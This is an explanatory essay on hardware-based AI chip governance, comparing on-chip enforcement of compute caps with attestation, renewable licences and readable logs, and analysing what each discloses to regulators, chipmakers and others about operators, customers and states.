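# Whether attestation, renewable licences and readable logs undo the privacy gained by enforcing AI chip rules on the chip itself

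## What does local enforcement keep private, and what do hybrids add?

An AI chip is a high-performance processor, usually one of thousands in a data centre, that companies and states use to train or run AI models. Governments that want to set rules for AI are interested in these chips because they are easier to control than the other things a developer needs, such as data and algorithms, which can cross a border in seconds. Chips are physical objects, and a handful of firms design and make nearly all the advanced ones. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), so a rule aimed at them would leave almost all other computing unaffected.

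There are two broad ways to enforce a rule on AI chips. Under usage reporting, an authority receives regular disclosures of who uses chips, how much and for what. Under local enforcement, the chip applies the rule itself and reports its use to no one, much as an iPhone blocks an unauthorised app. The authority is whoever checks chips or issues licences for them, and could be a regulator, a chipmaker or several states acting together. The operator is the company or state body that holds and runs the chips, not the people whose work runs on them.

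One detailed proposal for local enforcement is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* as a tamper-proof enclosure containing the AI chip and an openly auditable "guarantee processor", which can check or enforce rules about what the chip does.

### A compute cap, with and without reports

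A rule could cap the compute used in one training run at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP, the usual unit for such a cap, is a single step of arithmetic. Existing laws have used similar thresholds. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵. Both thresholds trigger paperwork rather than a ban, and both rely on figures that developers supply themselves, as Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

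An authority that wants to check a developer's report has to collect information that the report left out. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw and traffic for billing and fraud detection. Records like these can also reveal what kind of work a customer is doing. Ansari cites classifiers that used them to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, although nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Identity checks like those that banks perform would add the customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose.

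US lawmakers are now most active on location. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is negotiating as part of the annual defence bill, would require a way to tell whether an exported chip has been diverted to a forbidden destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists the options in the draft: facility inspections, a formal statement from the company, or timed signals that show roughly where a chip is. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), one of these would be enough, and the Commerce Department would decide which.

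The flexHEG design can enforce the same cap locally, using a guarantee processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions that pass. The processor counts the operations that go into each intermediate result, such as a partly trained set of weights (the numbers that make up a model). When that result moves to another chip, a signed receipt carries the count with it, and the next guarantee processor adds the operations done on its own chip. If three groups of chips have put 3, 4 and 2 × 10²⁵ operations into a model, the total is 9 × 10²⁵, which is under the cap. A further step of 2 × 10²⁵ would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the processor blocks that step. The receipts pass from chip to chip, and none has to reach the authority. Real bookkeeping is harder than this example, because the processors must avoid counting the same work twice.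 Petrie and colleagues also list as an open problem how to stop an operator from bringing in outside computation disguised as training data.

| What the authority learns about | Usage reporting | Local enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The operator; with identity checks, also the customer, its owners and key staff | Nothing |
| Location | The data centre or the country, from a registry, an inspection or timed signals | Nothing |
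| Amount of use | The compute in each reported run, and often total chip-hours | Only that no run on intact chips exceeds the cap |
| Content of the work | The stated purpose, plus whatever power and traffic records suggest | Nothing |

The right-hand column shows the privacy case for local enforcement. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) lists a limit on training compute first among its possible rules. It says that local checking would remove the need for central chip registries, geolocation and even human inspections.

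That case covers only what the authority learns. A cloud company would still keep its billing records, whatever the chip did. Privacy is not the same as freedom, and Petrie and colleagues concede that whoever sets the rules for such chips needs few resources to exert great power over how people use them. The left-hand column could also change. Guarantee processors could combine their receipts into a single claim that a model took less than some amount of compute. The operator could then send that claim to a regulator without giving the exact figure.

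### What the chip needs

A chip relies on its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware, to enforce a rule. An operator who could replace the firmware could remove the rule, so the chip needs a way to check that its firmware is genuine.

Digital signatures let a chip check that its software is authentic. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key and a public key, and uses the private key to compute a short code, the signature, from a file. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that file. If someone alters the file, the check fails. Secure boot runs this check whenever the chip powers on. A small program in permanent memory runs first, checks the signature on the next piece of software, and hands over control only if the signature is valid.

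The chip can also sign messages with a device key, a private key that belongs to one chip and should never leave it. The maker fuses the key into the chip, or the chip generates it internally. A valid signature shows which chip a message came from, which makes the message believable but reduces privacy by identifying the sender. O'Gara and colleagues would store the matching public keys in a registry, so that a verifier can compare a chip's messages with a record of who owns the chip.

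A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. The rest of the machine, including software the operator controls, cannot read or change the programs running there. Cloud companies use TEEs to let customers run confidential work on rented hardware, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has one. A regulator could use the same protection to get honest measurements from a machine whose operator might prefer to falsify them. The threat is different, though, because the untrusted operator has sole possession of the chip, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the physical security of today's TEEs is inadequate in that situation.

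That is why most proposals also put an enclosure around the chip. A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but does not prevent one. A tamper-proof enclosure would defeat every attacker who matters. Some enclosures also respond to an intrusion, for example by erasing the device key, and the flexHEG design can permanently disable the chip. Ansari argues that tamper evidence, on the model of nuclear inspections, is the right standard to aim for. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats tamper evidence as a feasible next step that could suffice where occasional physical inspections are possible.

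Under local enforcement, an intact chip sends the authority nothing, and neither does a chip whose cap someone has disabled, so the two look the same from outside. Evidence of tampering helps only if someone sees it, and nobody has a reason to inspect a chip that sends nothing. The authority's belief that no run exceeds the cap therefore rests on an assumption it cannot confirm, that every chip is still intact. A perfect enclosure would solve this by ruining any chip that someone opened. The authority would then have to trust the enclosure completely, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such trust in a technology that has not yet been widely used.

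### Attestation, licences and logs

A hybrid keeps local enforcement and adds a feature that lets an outsider check it. Designers have proposed three such features, and information moves differently in each.

In attestation, the chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware or of some other part of its state, signs it with a key held inside the chip, and sends it to the authority, which compares it with the approved fingerprint. Google uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that no one has compromised the chips in its data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that AI chips attest to their compliance at regular intervals and that a licensing or oversight authority check the result.

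A renewable licence is a signed file that lets a chip run for a set time or amount of work, after which the chip needs a new one. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes an offline form, in which the file sets a budget and an expiry date and the chip checks both without contacting a network. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down. In one design from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari summarises, it drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells access to some processor features through licences. The file contains no report on the chip's work, although issuing it can disclose other information.

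The chip, or a device beside it, keeps a readable log in a form that would show any later alteration. The log stays there until an inspector opens it, so in ordinary operation it discloses nothing to outsiders, but it may hold far more about the work than an attestation does. In a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, firmware saves snapshots of a model's weights during training and computes a fingerprint of each, and inspectors later examine the logs of a sample of chips. Shavit also allows for sending the data to a trusted server, which would make the scheme a form of reporting.

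Attestation and logs can help an authority detect tampering. A licence mainly limits how long a defeated or stolen chip stays useful, and it can do this even if nobody finds out what happened to the chip.

If smugglers take a chip abroad and leave its firmware alone, an attestation that covers only firmware would not reveal the theft, but the new holder could not get the next licence. If licences last 90 days, the smugglers have none in reserve and the theft happens at a random moment, the chip has 45 days of use left on average and never more than 90. Petrie and colleagues consider expiry the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the person who holds a chip controls what reaches it and could block a command to stop.

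If an attacker disables the compute cap but leaves the licence check working, the operator can keep renewing the licence because the authority has no sign of tampering. If the attacker also defeats the licence check, the chip can keep running after its licence expires. A failed attestation or an altered log can reveal tampering but does not stop the chip; someone still has to withhold a licence, send inspectors or go to court. Attestation also depends on the device key staying secret, because an attacker who copies it can sign false statements.

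Several designs therefore combine the two functions. In the CNAS report's example architecture, a security module blocks the chip unless its firmware is valid and up to date and, if the rules require a licence, the licence is current. The architecture also offers remote attestation. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless its operator installs a firmware update about every three months, which would limit how long a known software flaw can be exploited.

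### Whose privacy, and from whom

Operators have trade secrets to protect, and a rival can learn a good deal from the size and timing of a training run. O'Gara and colleagues worry that leaks, or even the fear of them, would push developers to work faster and less carefully.

The operator's customers have a separate interest in privacy. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) distinguishes between the operator of the hardware, the tenant who runs software on it, and the user who sends data to that software. A company that rents chips to run a chatbot is a tenant, and the person typing into the chatbot is a user. A detailed log of the work might disclose something about that person's conversation, but a fingerprint of the firmware need not.

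States also operate AI chips, and are often the most sensitive operators. A rule meant to prevent dangerous uses of AI would presumably have to cover government and military chips, and even the number of those chips in service may be secret.

The regulator is the most obvious recipient of the data and could misuse it. O'Gara and colleagues add that a body with that much information would attract attackers even if it behaved well. They cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency built with a back door so that agencies with legal authority could listen to calls. Objections about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. The CNAS report says that governance on the chip requires neither back doors nor secret monitoring, so the operator should at least know what a hybrid discloses.

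A chipmaker may also learn things if it issues the licences or checks the attestations. Some relevant data already exists. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to monitor their chips across data centres, and its data could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America. A network observer, meaning anyone who can watch traffic between a data centre and the authority, may notice how many messages pass and when, even if encryption hides their contents.

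For an operator abroad, the regulator or the chipmaker's home state is a foreign power, and messages that would be routine at home give it intelligence about national computing capacity. A state that can withhold licences can also switch off another country's chips. Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable, however the chips are engineered.

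## Does any report back defeat the purpose?

A hybrid either sends information to an outsider or stores it for an outsider to read. Some people think this gives up the privacy that made local enforcement attractive. Others think a small enough disclosure gives away almost no privacy, or that there was never much to lose.

### Dalrymple's original version

The strictest position comes from David Dalrymple, who developed the original flexHEG concept. Several states would agree on a public set of rules, and each chip would apply them without software bugs or any possibility of tampering. The chip would send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, describe this version in an appendix and explain why they have moved away from it.

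Updates threaten any such promise, because new firmware could make a chip that reports nothing start reporting everything. Dalrymple therefore wanted the rules to limit later rules, so that no update could add a reporting requirement.

In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (also known as Davidad) starts from three things that security engineers protect, which are confidentiality (nobody else can read your data), integrity (nobody else can change it) and availability (nobody can stop you from running a computation). The operator keeps control of confidentiality and integrity. The authority can affect only availability, so it can block a computation under policies it has disclosed, but it cannot read one.

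Every core function must also work behind a data diode, a connection that lets data in but not out. For instance, a chip could determine its location from signed satellite broadcasts without sending anything back. New rules could arrive by broadcast too, perhaps every ten minutes.

A data diode protects against a future reporting rule better than any firmware restriction, because no update can send data out through a connection that only runs inward. But an update could still make the chip stop working until the operator carried a signed report out by hand. Most commercial data centres could not use a diode, because they have to send answers to their customers.

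### Reasons for relaxing it

Petrie and colleagues give several reasons for giving up the strict version, and some are stronger than others.

A chip cannot detect a user's intent. When someone searches a computer system for weaknesses, the computation looks the same whether they want to repair them or exploit them. Many safety properties of advanced models are also too vague for a chip to test. Petrie and colleagues conclude that operators will have to share at least some information with an authority.

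This is right for rules about purpose, but enforcing a compute cap only requires counting. A chip cannot attest to a computation's purpose because it cannot detect it. The authority would have to learn the purpose from the operator, whistleblowers or intelligence agencies, and a hybrid would add little to what they provide.

Even a compute cap depends on whether data from outside is really the product of an earlier run, which the chip cannot determine alone. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that an auditor could inspect samples of the data. Alternatively, the chip could accept only data whose fingerprint had been public for some months, so nobody would need to inspect the data itself. With a three-month delay and a cap of 10²⁶ operations, a developer trying to reach 10²⁷ would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. The delay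 is more private than the audit, but it also slows honest developers.

The doubt about flawless hardware is harder to answer. Davidad is confident about software, and cites a 2013–2017 project by the US defence research agency DARPA that showed engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs. But Davidad calls protection against physical attack "less clearly possible". An authority could hardly base a treaty on perfect enclosures when the scheme's inventor has that reservation. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections.

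Inspectors need a registry of who owns the chips and where they are. It has to be complete, because random checks can only catch altered chips that are listed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that testers examine about 1 in every 1,000 finished chips in detail. If an attacker had compromised 1,000 chips, the testers would pick at least one of them 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The same calculation applies to listed chips in data centres, but an operator who kept 1,000 altered chips off the registry would run no risk from random checks.

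States may also see a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. Aarne and Petrie worry that one state could secretly learn to disable the rules on its own chips. Its rivals' chips would still enforce the rules, so the cheating state could build up a lead while the others worked out how to disable them too. If the chips only verified compliance, the rivals could abandon the agreement as soon as they discovered the cheating.

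The last difficulty is limiting future updates. Engineers would need a formal language for rules, and would have to define precisely in that language what counts as "phoning home" (sending information back) or a "back door". They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever update, so it would have to be right the first time. Even if all this worked, Petrie and colleagues see little guarantee that the people with power over the rules would accept these limits.

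A narrower limit looks more feasible. Aarne and Petrie describe a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. For a compute cap, the chip would only need to compare two numbers, accepting a change from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ and refusing a change from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵. The chip would have no such simple test for a duty to report, because that isn't a number. A ratchet would also stop an authority from tightening the cap in response to a new danger, which is one of the main reasons to allow updates.

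Petrie and colleagues prefer chips that verify claims and never force an update. The operator decides whether to produce a claim, and the chip keeps working if the operator declines. A government can still require the claim by law, but it must punish refusal by ordinary means. Petrie and colleagues think this arrangement best keeps the spirit of the original because the chip itself does not coerce the operator.

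This approach has two drawbacks. First, the chip no longer blocks the step that takes a training run over the cap, so an operator can exceed the cap but can't then prove that it stayed under. Second, optional updates may reduce privacy. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could delay installing an update and be the only party still able to break the new rules. Other states would then want more reports, to prove which firmware each chip was running.

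The revised version replaces a promise that nothing leaves the chip with a promise that nothing leaves without the operator's consent. This protects operators, but it does less for their customers, who have no say in the decision.

### Is a small claim surveillance?

Supporters of hybrids reply that a claim can be so narrow that nobody would call it monitoring. CNAS describes verification as something the chip's user does. The user makes a claim about the work, and the TEE lets the other party trust it without seeing sensitive data. An essay from IFP, a US think tank, compares the idea to an odometer. Buyers distrusted used cars until sellers could show how far a car had travelled, which an odometer does without revealing the route.

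Gloria Z calls the choice between verification and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy" in the post on TEEs, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but not on its behalf. Rules could require a company to run its model only inside software that applies safety filters and access controls. An auditor would read the software's code and check an attestation that the chip was running exactly that code, without ever seeing a user's conversation. The same method could show that a government was not using AI for surveillance.

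This is a good argument about what a single claim discloses, but it is weaker on whether a single claim is enough. An attestation from one protected area of a machine doesn't show what else the machine is doing, which Gloria Z regards as a gaping hole. In Gloria Z's example, an operator hides 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. In under four months, the hidden capacity would perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

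The result depends heavily on the threshold. The same hidden share would take more than 30 years to reach a cap of 10²⁶. An authority with a high cap can therefore tolerate gaps in what it knows about a data centre of this size, while one with a low cap has to account for nearly everything. Gloria Z lists ways to close the gap, including counters on the chip, power readings and network measurements. Some of these are the same records that make usage reporting intrusive, and researchers have shown that such counters can leak secrets from a TEE.

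Petrie and colleagues propose a more private method, which they call compute accounting. To prove that no forbidden run took place, the guarantee processors add up the receipts for all permitted work and confirm that the total matches the data centre's full capacity. Only the conclusion has to leave the data centre. But to trust it, the verifier must know the full capacity, and therefore how many chips there are.

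### Could the channel grow?

A chip that reports little now won't reassure someone who expects it to have to report more later. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) compares hardware governance to digital rights management, the technology that lets a film or software company restrict what customers do with a product they have bought. In both cases the device enforces someone else's rules against the person who holds it. Rohlf expects licensed chips to report their usage to whoever granted the licence.

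Rohlf mainly objects that the security would have to be nearly perfect, and the essay does not develop the point about reporting. Some designs also don't fit the description, since a chip can check an offline licence without sending anything. But supporters of these systems have described how a licence could become a reporting duty. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an authority could renew a licence only after auditors had received evidence that the operator was following the rules. CNAS recommends licences partly for cases where a user refuses legally required verification. In either case, the licensor could ask for more evidence at the next renewal without changing the chip.

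O'Gara and colleagues concede that these mechanisms unavoidably create new communication channels, which they want to be highly secure. They would exempt gaming chips and other lower-risk hardware. But they expect that cheaper hardware may one day be able to train dangerous models, and that more chips might then need monitoring. They propose reviewing the rules at least once a year. A review could narrow the rules or extend them to more chips.

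Open designs help with part of this problem. Petrie and Aarne aim for designs with no back doors for surveillance or control, and want outsiders to be able to verify this. Such inspection can expose a secret channel, but it can't stop a regulator with the power to impose a new reporting rule from doing so openly. Davidad's requirement has a similar gap, because it rules out covert surveillance whatever later updates contain, but not surveillance under an announced rule.

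### Was there much privacy to lose?

Others argue that the privacy case for local enforcement was weak from the start. CNAS says that on-chip mechanisms would need a way to track who owns data-centre AI chips, along with some inspections. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* promised that local checks would make registries and inspections unnecessary, but this depended on the demanding condition that nobody, however skilled, could bypass the check without ruining the chip.

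Aarne and Petrie name three conditions for doing without a registry. Every enclosure would have to be perfectly tamper-proof, the chips would have to block every violation so that nobody needed to find and punish offenders, and chips without the mechanism would have to be of no concern. Better engineering of the flexHEG chip cannot meet the third condition, which concerns other chips. They think the conditions are very unlikely to all be met when states first rely on the technology, though a mature system might leave most AI chips largely untracked.

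Licensing chips individually requires a list of them, because a licensor must know that a chip exists to issue a licence for it. The licensor does not strictly need the owner's name, but must know who is supposed to have the chip to refuse a licence for a smuggled one. A general firmware update, signed once and valid on every chip, requires no list.

Much of the information a chip registry would hold already exists. According to Aarne and Petrie, a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of data-centre AI chips, in a limited number of large sites, and export controls require records. They think a census could reach very high coverage with little trouble. A registry entry for a large cloud company would therefore reveal little that its government could not already find out.

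But those buildings also contain other people's work. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, deals with protecting sensitive workloads that organisations move to the cloud. A hospital or law firm that rents chips still has secrets to protect, even if a well-known company owns them. For government and military chips, O'Gara and colleagues warn that new mechanisms could give spies another way into hardware that is already a major target for espionage.

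The harm from reporting depends on what is disclosed and about whom. A registry of commercial chips does little harm to a hospital that uses a cloud company's chips, since it lists only the company and the site. A report or log that describes the hospital's work could do more harm. For a military operator, even a registry is harmful, because it would disclose how many chips there are and where. The privacy case for on-chip enforcement is therefore weak for the ownership of commercial chips, but much stronger for the content of the work and for state facilities.

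### How much, by whose choice, and on whose terms

Much of the disagreement comes from running together how much a design discloses, whether disclosure is voluntary, and who can change the terms.

To limit how much is disclosed, O'Gara and colleagues recommend sharing only specified data with as few people as possible. They would use trusted execution environments (TEEs) so that an auditor could test a model without being able to take its weights. These measures reduce what is reported, but reporting can still be compulsory.

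Aarne and Petrie argue that their mechanisms allow "deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance". The user always knows what a claim contains and can refuse to make it, for example if the demand is illegal. They also expect that states that refuse to verify may face retaliation. The law or a treaty partner may still require a claim that the chip lets the user refuse.

It still matters whether the law or the chip compels the report. If the law requires a report but the chip runs without one, an operator who thinks the requirement unlawful can refuse and argue the case in court. If the chip stops without the report, the operator loses the use of the hardware before any court hears the case, and most would give in. O'Gara and colleagues want disclosure only with the knowledge and consent of the hardware's owner or operator. That rule is useful, but a cloud company could consent to a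 disclosure about its customers' work, so the customers' consent should count too when a report describes that work.

O'Gara and colleagues propose legal limits, perhaps even constitutional ones, on what officials may collect, as well as judicial review and protection for whistleblowers. They also suggest that chips accept an update only if several international parties have approved it.

| Arrangement | What the authority receives | If the operator refuses | Who can change the terms |
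|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple's original version | Nothing | No report to refuse | Several states, within limits fixed in advance |
| Verification without forced updates | A narrow claim, such as "below 10²⁶ operations" | The chip keeps running; a government or treaty partner may respond | The operator, who chooses whether to install updates; a government can change the law |
| Binding commitment | Proof that the chip will follow a rule until a set date | Free to refuse beforehand, but cannot withdraw early | Not the operator, until the date passes |
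| Licence that depends on evidence | Whatever evidence the licensor asks for | The chip stops or slows when the licence expires | The licensor, at each renewal |
| Usage reporting | Who uses the chips, how much and for what | Legal penalties | The legislature or regulator |

A licence that depends on evidence is the worst of these for privacy in the long run, even if the first report is tiny, because the licensor sets the terms and an operator who refuses them cannot keep working.

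### Limits on the authority's power

Petrie and colleagues describe two mechanisms that would weaken the authority's control. One is a binding commitment, in which an operator locks its own chips to a rule it chooses for a fixed period. The operator cannot undo this early, and the chips can prove to others that the commitment is in place. Two rival states could each commit to the same compute cap for a year without having to give a common authority power over them or report their training runs to each other.

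Each state would hesitate to go first, so they could take turns committing a small share of their chips at a time. They could also promise to renew well before the year was up, so that if one failed to renew on time, the other would have some warning. This commitment still depends on the enclosure, and it covers only the chips a state admits to having.

The second device is a baseline ruleset, a simple set of permissions that a chip falls back on when its licence or rules expire. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline could allow any computation on a cluster (a group of linked chips) too small to be dangerous, if the cluster's connection to the outside was too slow for it to join a larger one. It could also permanently allow workloads that an authority had signed as safe, such as running an approved model with its safeguards on.

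This would reduce disclosure as well as power. If the baseline covered the most popular models, most of the chips that serve those models could run without a licence, and their operators would not have to request renewals. Only operators who wanted to develop new models or run other large workloads would have to apply.

A baseline would also help when states disagree about new rules. In the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie propose, every major state or bloc must sign an update, and the rules expire after about three months. One state could veto a new reporting duty, and a majority could extend the old rules while talks continued. But the majority could also let the rules expire, which would lock every chip, including its own, and put the objecting state under heavy pressure to sign. If the chips fell back to a baseline instead of locking, ordinary services could continue and the state could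 hold out for longer. Operators and their customers have no veto in this scheme, so a baseline would not help them against a reporting duty that all the states wanted.

The baseline is only useful if it is permanent, which makes it hard to build. Nobody could reliably fix a loophole in it later, or withdraw approval from a model that turned out to be dangerous. Aarne and Petrie think a permanent baseline would be very challenging in early versions of the technology. It would also exclude the largest training runs, so frontier developers, whose work is the main target of a compute cap and among the most secret, would still need the authority's permission.

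## What does periodic attestation reveal?

An attestation shows whether a chip is running firmware that the authority has approved. It need not include anything about the work on the chip. But the authority must also know which chip the attestation came from and that it is recent, and must keep requesting new ones. Most of what attestation discloses comes from these extra requirements.

### One round, step by step

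The verifier is whoever checks the chip's reply. It could be the authority, a service the authority relies on, or a customer who wants to check a rented chip. The steps below broadly follow the order that a developer sets out for Nvidia's chips in the forum post *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a number it uses only once. The reply must include this number, so an operator cannot record a good reply, alter the firmware and play the recording back later. The nonce discloses nothing about the chip, but the verifier needs a network address to send it to.

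2. The chip measures its firmware by computing a fingerprint of each part. The verifier holds a list of known fingerprints, so a match shows exactly which version the chip is running, and therefore whether it has any known flaws.

3. The chip signs the fingerprints and the nonce with its device key, which Nvidia fuses into its recent chips at manufacture. The operator cannot change the key, so every signature the chip ever makes points to the same piece of hardware, even after a resale. This is called linkability, the ability to tell that two messages came from the same chip. Group signatures, which show only that some chip in a group signed, would weaken the link.

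4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate chain. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a genuine chip. The chain leads from the chip's own certificate to a root key that the chipmaker controls. Since each chip has its own certificate, sending it identifies the chip.

5. The verifier checks that the chipmaker has not revoked a certificate, for example because someone extracted the key. If the verifier downloads the whole list of revoked certificates and searches it privately, the chipmaker cannot tell which chip is under examination. If it asks about one certificate online, the chipmaker learns which chip it is and when the check took place.

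6. The verifier compares the fingerprints with the approved ones and records the result. It also knows when the reply arrived and from which address. If no reply arrives, the chip may be switched off, disconnected, broken, in transit or tampered with, and the verifier cannot tell which.

### What Nvidia's chips report

Nvidia already runs a system like this for customers who want to check a rented chip before sending it secret data, so the verifier usually acts for the customer. A regulator could use the same checks.

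Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a check reports about each of the company's AI chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs). The list includes a unique identifier, the hardware model, and the versions of the driver (the software that operates the GPU) and startup firmware. It also covers whether secure boot is on, debugging is enabled, the nonce matches and the certificates are still valid. Nothing on the list describes the workload, the number of operations or the chip's location.

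Some details reveal how an operator has arranged its machines. One optional item lists the GPU's connections to the switches that link it to other GPUs. Intel's attestation service can check Nvidia's chips, and Intel says a single request can cover up to eight GPUs. If the operator sends one request per server, the grouping shows which chips share a server.

With the remote option, software on the operator's machine collects the evidence and sends it to Nvidia's cloud, which returns a signed result. Nvidia's privacy notice for this service covers IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. Nvidia promises to delete the data once it no longer needs it to run, secure or debug the service, but sets no deadline.

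Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends this option. The service checks the evidence inside a protected area of Nvidia's cloud, where the operator cannot change the result, which matters a great deal if the operator is under suspicion.

Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes the local option, which compares the fingerprints on the operator's own machine. The evidence stays on site, but the machine still contacts two Nvidia services. One supplies the approved fingerprints. Documentation from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, shows that this service files them under names that include the chip family and the driver or firmware version, so requesting a set of fingerprints discloses the version.

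The other service reports whether a certificate is still good. Each query contains the certificate's serial number, and the sample answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for one day. An operator who wanted an up-to-date answer for every chip would have to ask every day. Nvidia would then receive a daily list of the operator's chips without seeing any of the evidence.

A third arrangement, Trust Outpost, avoids most of this by storing the fingerprints and certificate data on site. Individual checks need not reach Nvidia, although the operator must still refresh the stored data from time to time. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost as an option for sites that are offline or have strict rules about where data may go.

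| Arrangement | Who judges the evidence | What Nvidia can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Remote service | Nvidia | The full evidence, the chip's identity, the network address and the time of each check |
| Local verifier | The operator's machine | The version requested, certificate serial numbers, the network address and the time of each lookup |
| Local verifier with Trust Outpost | The operator's machine | Who has the software, and when it refreshes its data |

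The local arrangements are more private partly because they only assure an operator that its own chips are sound. An authority cannot rely on the operator's check of itself. It would have to trust a verifier that the operator could not alter, or receive the evidence directly, in which case the chip's identity and firmware version would go to the authority instead of Nvidia.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

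In 2025 Nvidia announced that from 15 August its attestation services, until then open to anyone, would require a key linked to a customer account. Requests without a key would be slower. An account key shows which customer made a request, whereas an IP address might show only that the request came from a large data centre.

The reports have also become more detailed. According to Nvidia's release notes, in April 2025 the remote service began to offer separate results for checks it had previously bundled together. This helps an operator find a fault, but it also gives anyone who receives the full report a more precise description of what is wrong with the chip.

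Nvidia's new contract terms allow customers to contact it less often, but they also expand the data it collects. In November 2025, Nvidia (2025) required customers who stored results for use in their own products to refresh them at least every 24 hours or label them stale. The terms that Nvidia (2026) updated in September drop the fixed interval and ask customers to publish how often they refresh. They also add service metadata and telemetry from the attestation software to the data Nvidia collects.

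Both versions require customers to keep records of their commercial use for at least three years after the subscription ends, and to let Nvidia or an auditor inspect them. The audits check payment and compliance with the contract, but even a customer who chooses local checking must keep records that Nvidia can ask to see.

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring tool, collects far more than an attestation does. In its 2026 introduction to the tool, Nvidia describes an optional service, installed by the customer, that tracks how heavily GPUs are used, how they are set up and what errors occur, sends this data to Nvidia's cloud, and uses the remote attestation service to confirm that the chips are sound. An operator who accepts both monitoring and attestation gives Nvidia the chips' identities and a continuing record of how busy they are.

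### A year of daily checks

An authority that checks 10,000 chips once a day collects 3.65 million signed records in a year. Each record contains little, but if the authority keeps them all, with identifiers, times and addresses, it can work out a good deal about the operator.

Purchases are the easiest to see, because new identifiers appear and the records include the hardware model. The authority can then estimate the operator's total capacity. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 of them perform 10¹⁹, and at full speed they would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations. If 2,000 more chips of the same model appear, the time falls to about 96 days. The authority therefore learns the earliest date the operator could finish a run of that size, which is commercially valuable to a rival developer, even though no chip has reported how many operations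 it performed.

Outages show up as gaps in the attestation record. If 400 chips at one address miss three daily checks and then all return, the likely cause is a power cut, a cooling failure or planned maintenance. If individual chips drop out and never return, the authority can estimate how often the operator's hardware fails.

A move shows up as a gap in attestations followed by a new address. If the identifiers reappear under a different customer's account, the operator has probably sold or leased the chips. These inferences are weaker than the ones about purchases. An operator could send all its traffic through one gateway, so that chips in several buildings appeared to share an address and could move between buildings without any visible sign.

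The timing of checks can also reveal when a customer starts work. Nvidia describes attestation as happening before a confidential workload receives any secrets. Under that arrangement, a check marks the start of a job, and a burst of checks suggests that a customer has begun something large. An authority that only wants to know whether chips are intact should set the times itself, on a fixed schedule or at random, so that they don't depend on the work.

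The records could also help an attacker. Anyone who stole them would have a list of chips with out-of-date firmware, sorted by owner and address.

Much of this depends on how long the authority keeps the data. If it deleted each chip's record when the next one arrived, it would hold 10,000 records at a time instead of 3.65 million, and would still notice a missed check. It could not reconstruct last spring's outages or trace a chip through three owners. But the operator would have to trust that the records were deleted, since it cannot see what the authority has copied.

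### The "all OK" signal

Petrie and Aarne suggest a simpler regular message. If an enclosure detects an intrusion and erases the chip's keys, someone needs to find out, so that nobody keeps using a chip that may be compromised. One option is for each chip to send a frequent "all OK" signal, and for someone to investigate any chip that fails to send it.

This works because a chip can no longer sign the signal if tampering destroys its device key, and the missing message then serves as the warning. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that would destroy the key in this way without a battery. The chip derives its key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, such as variations in the electrical properties of a mesh in its wall. Damage to the wall changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer produce the key.

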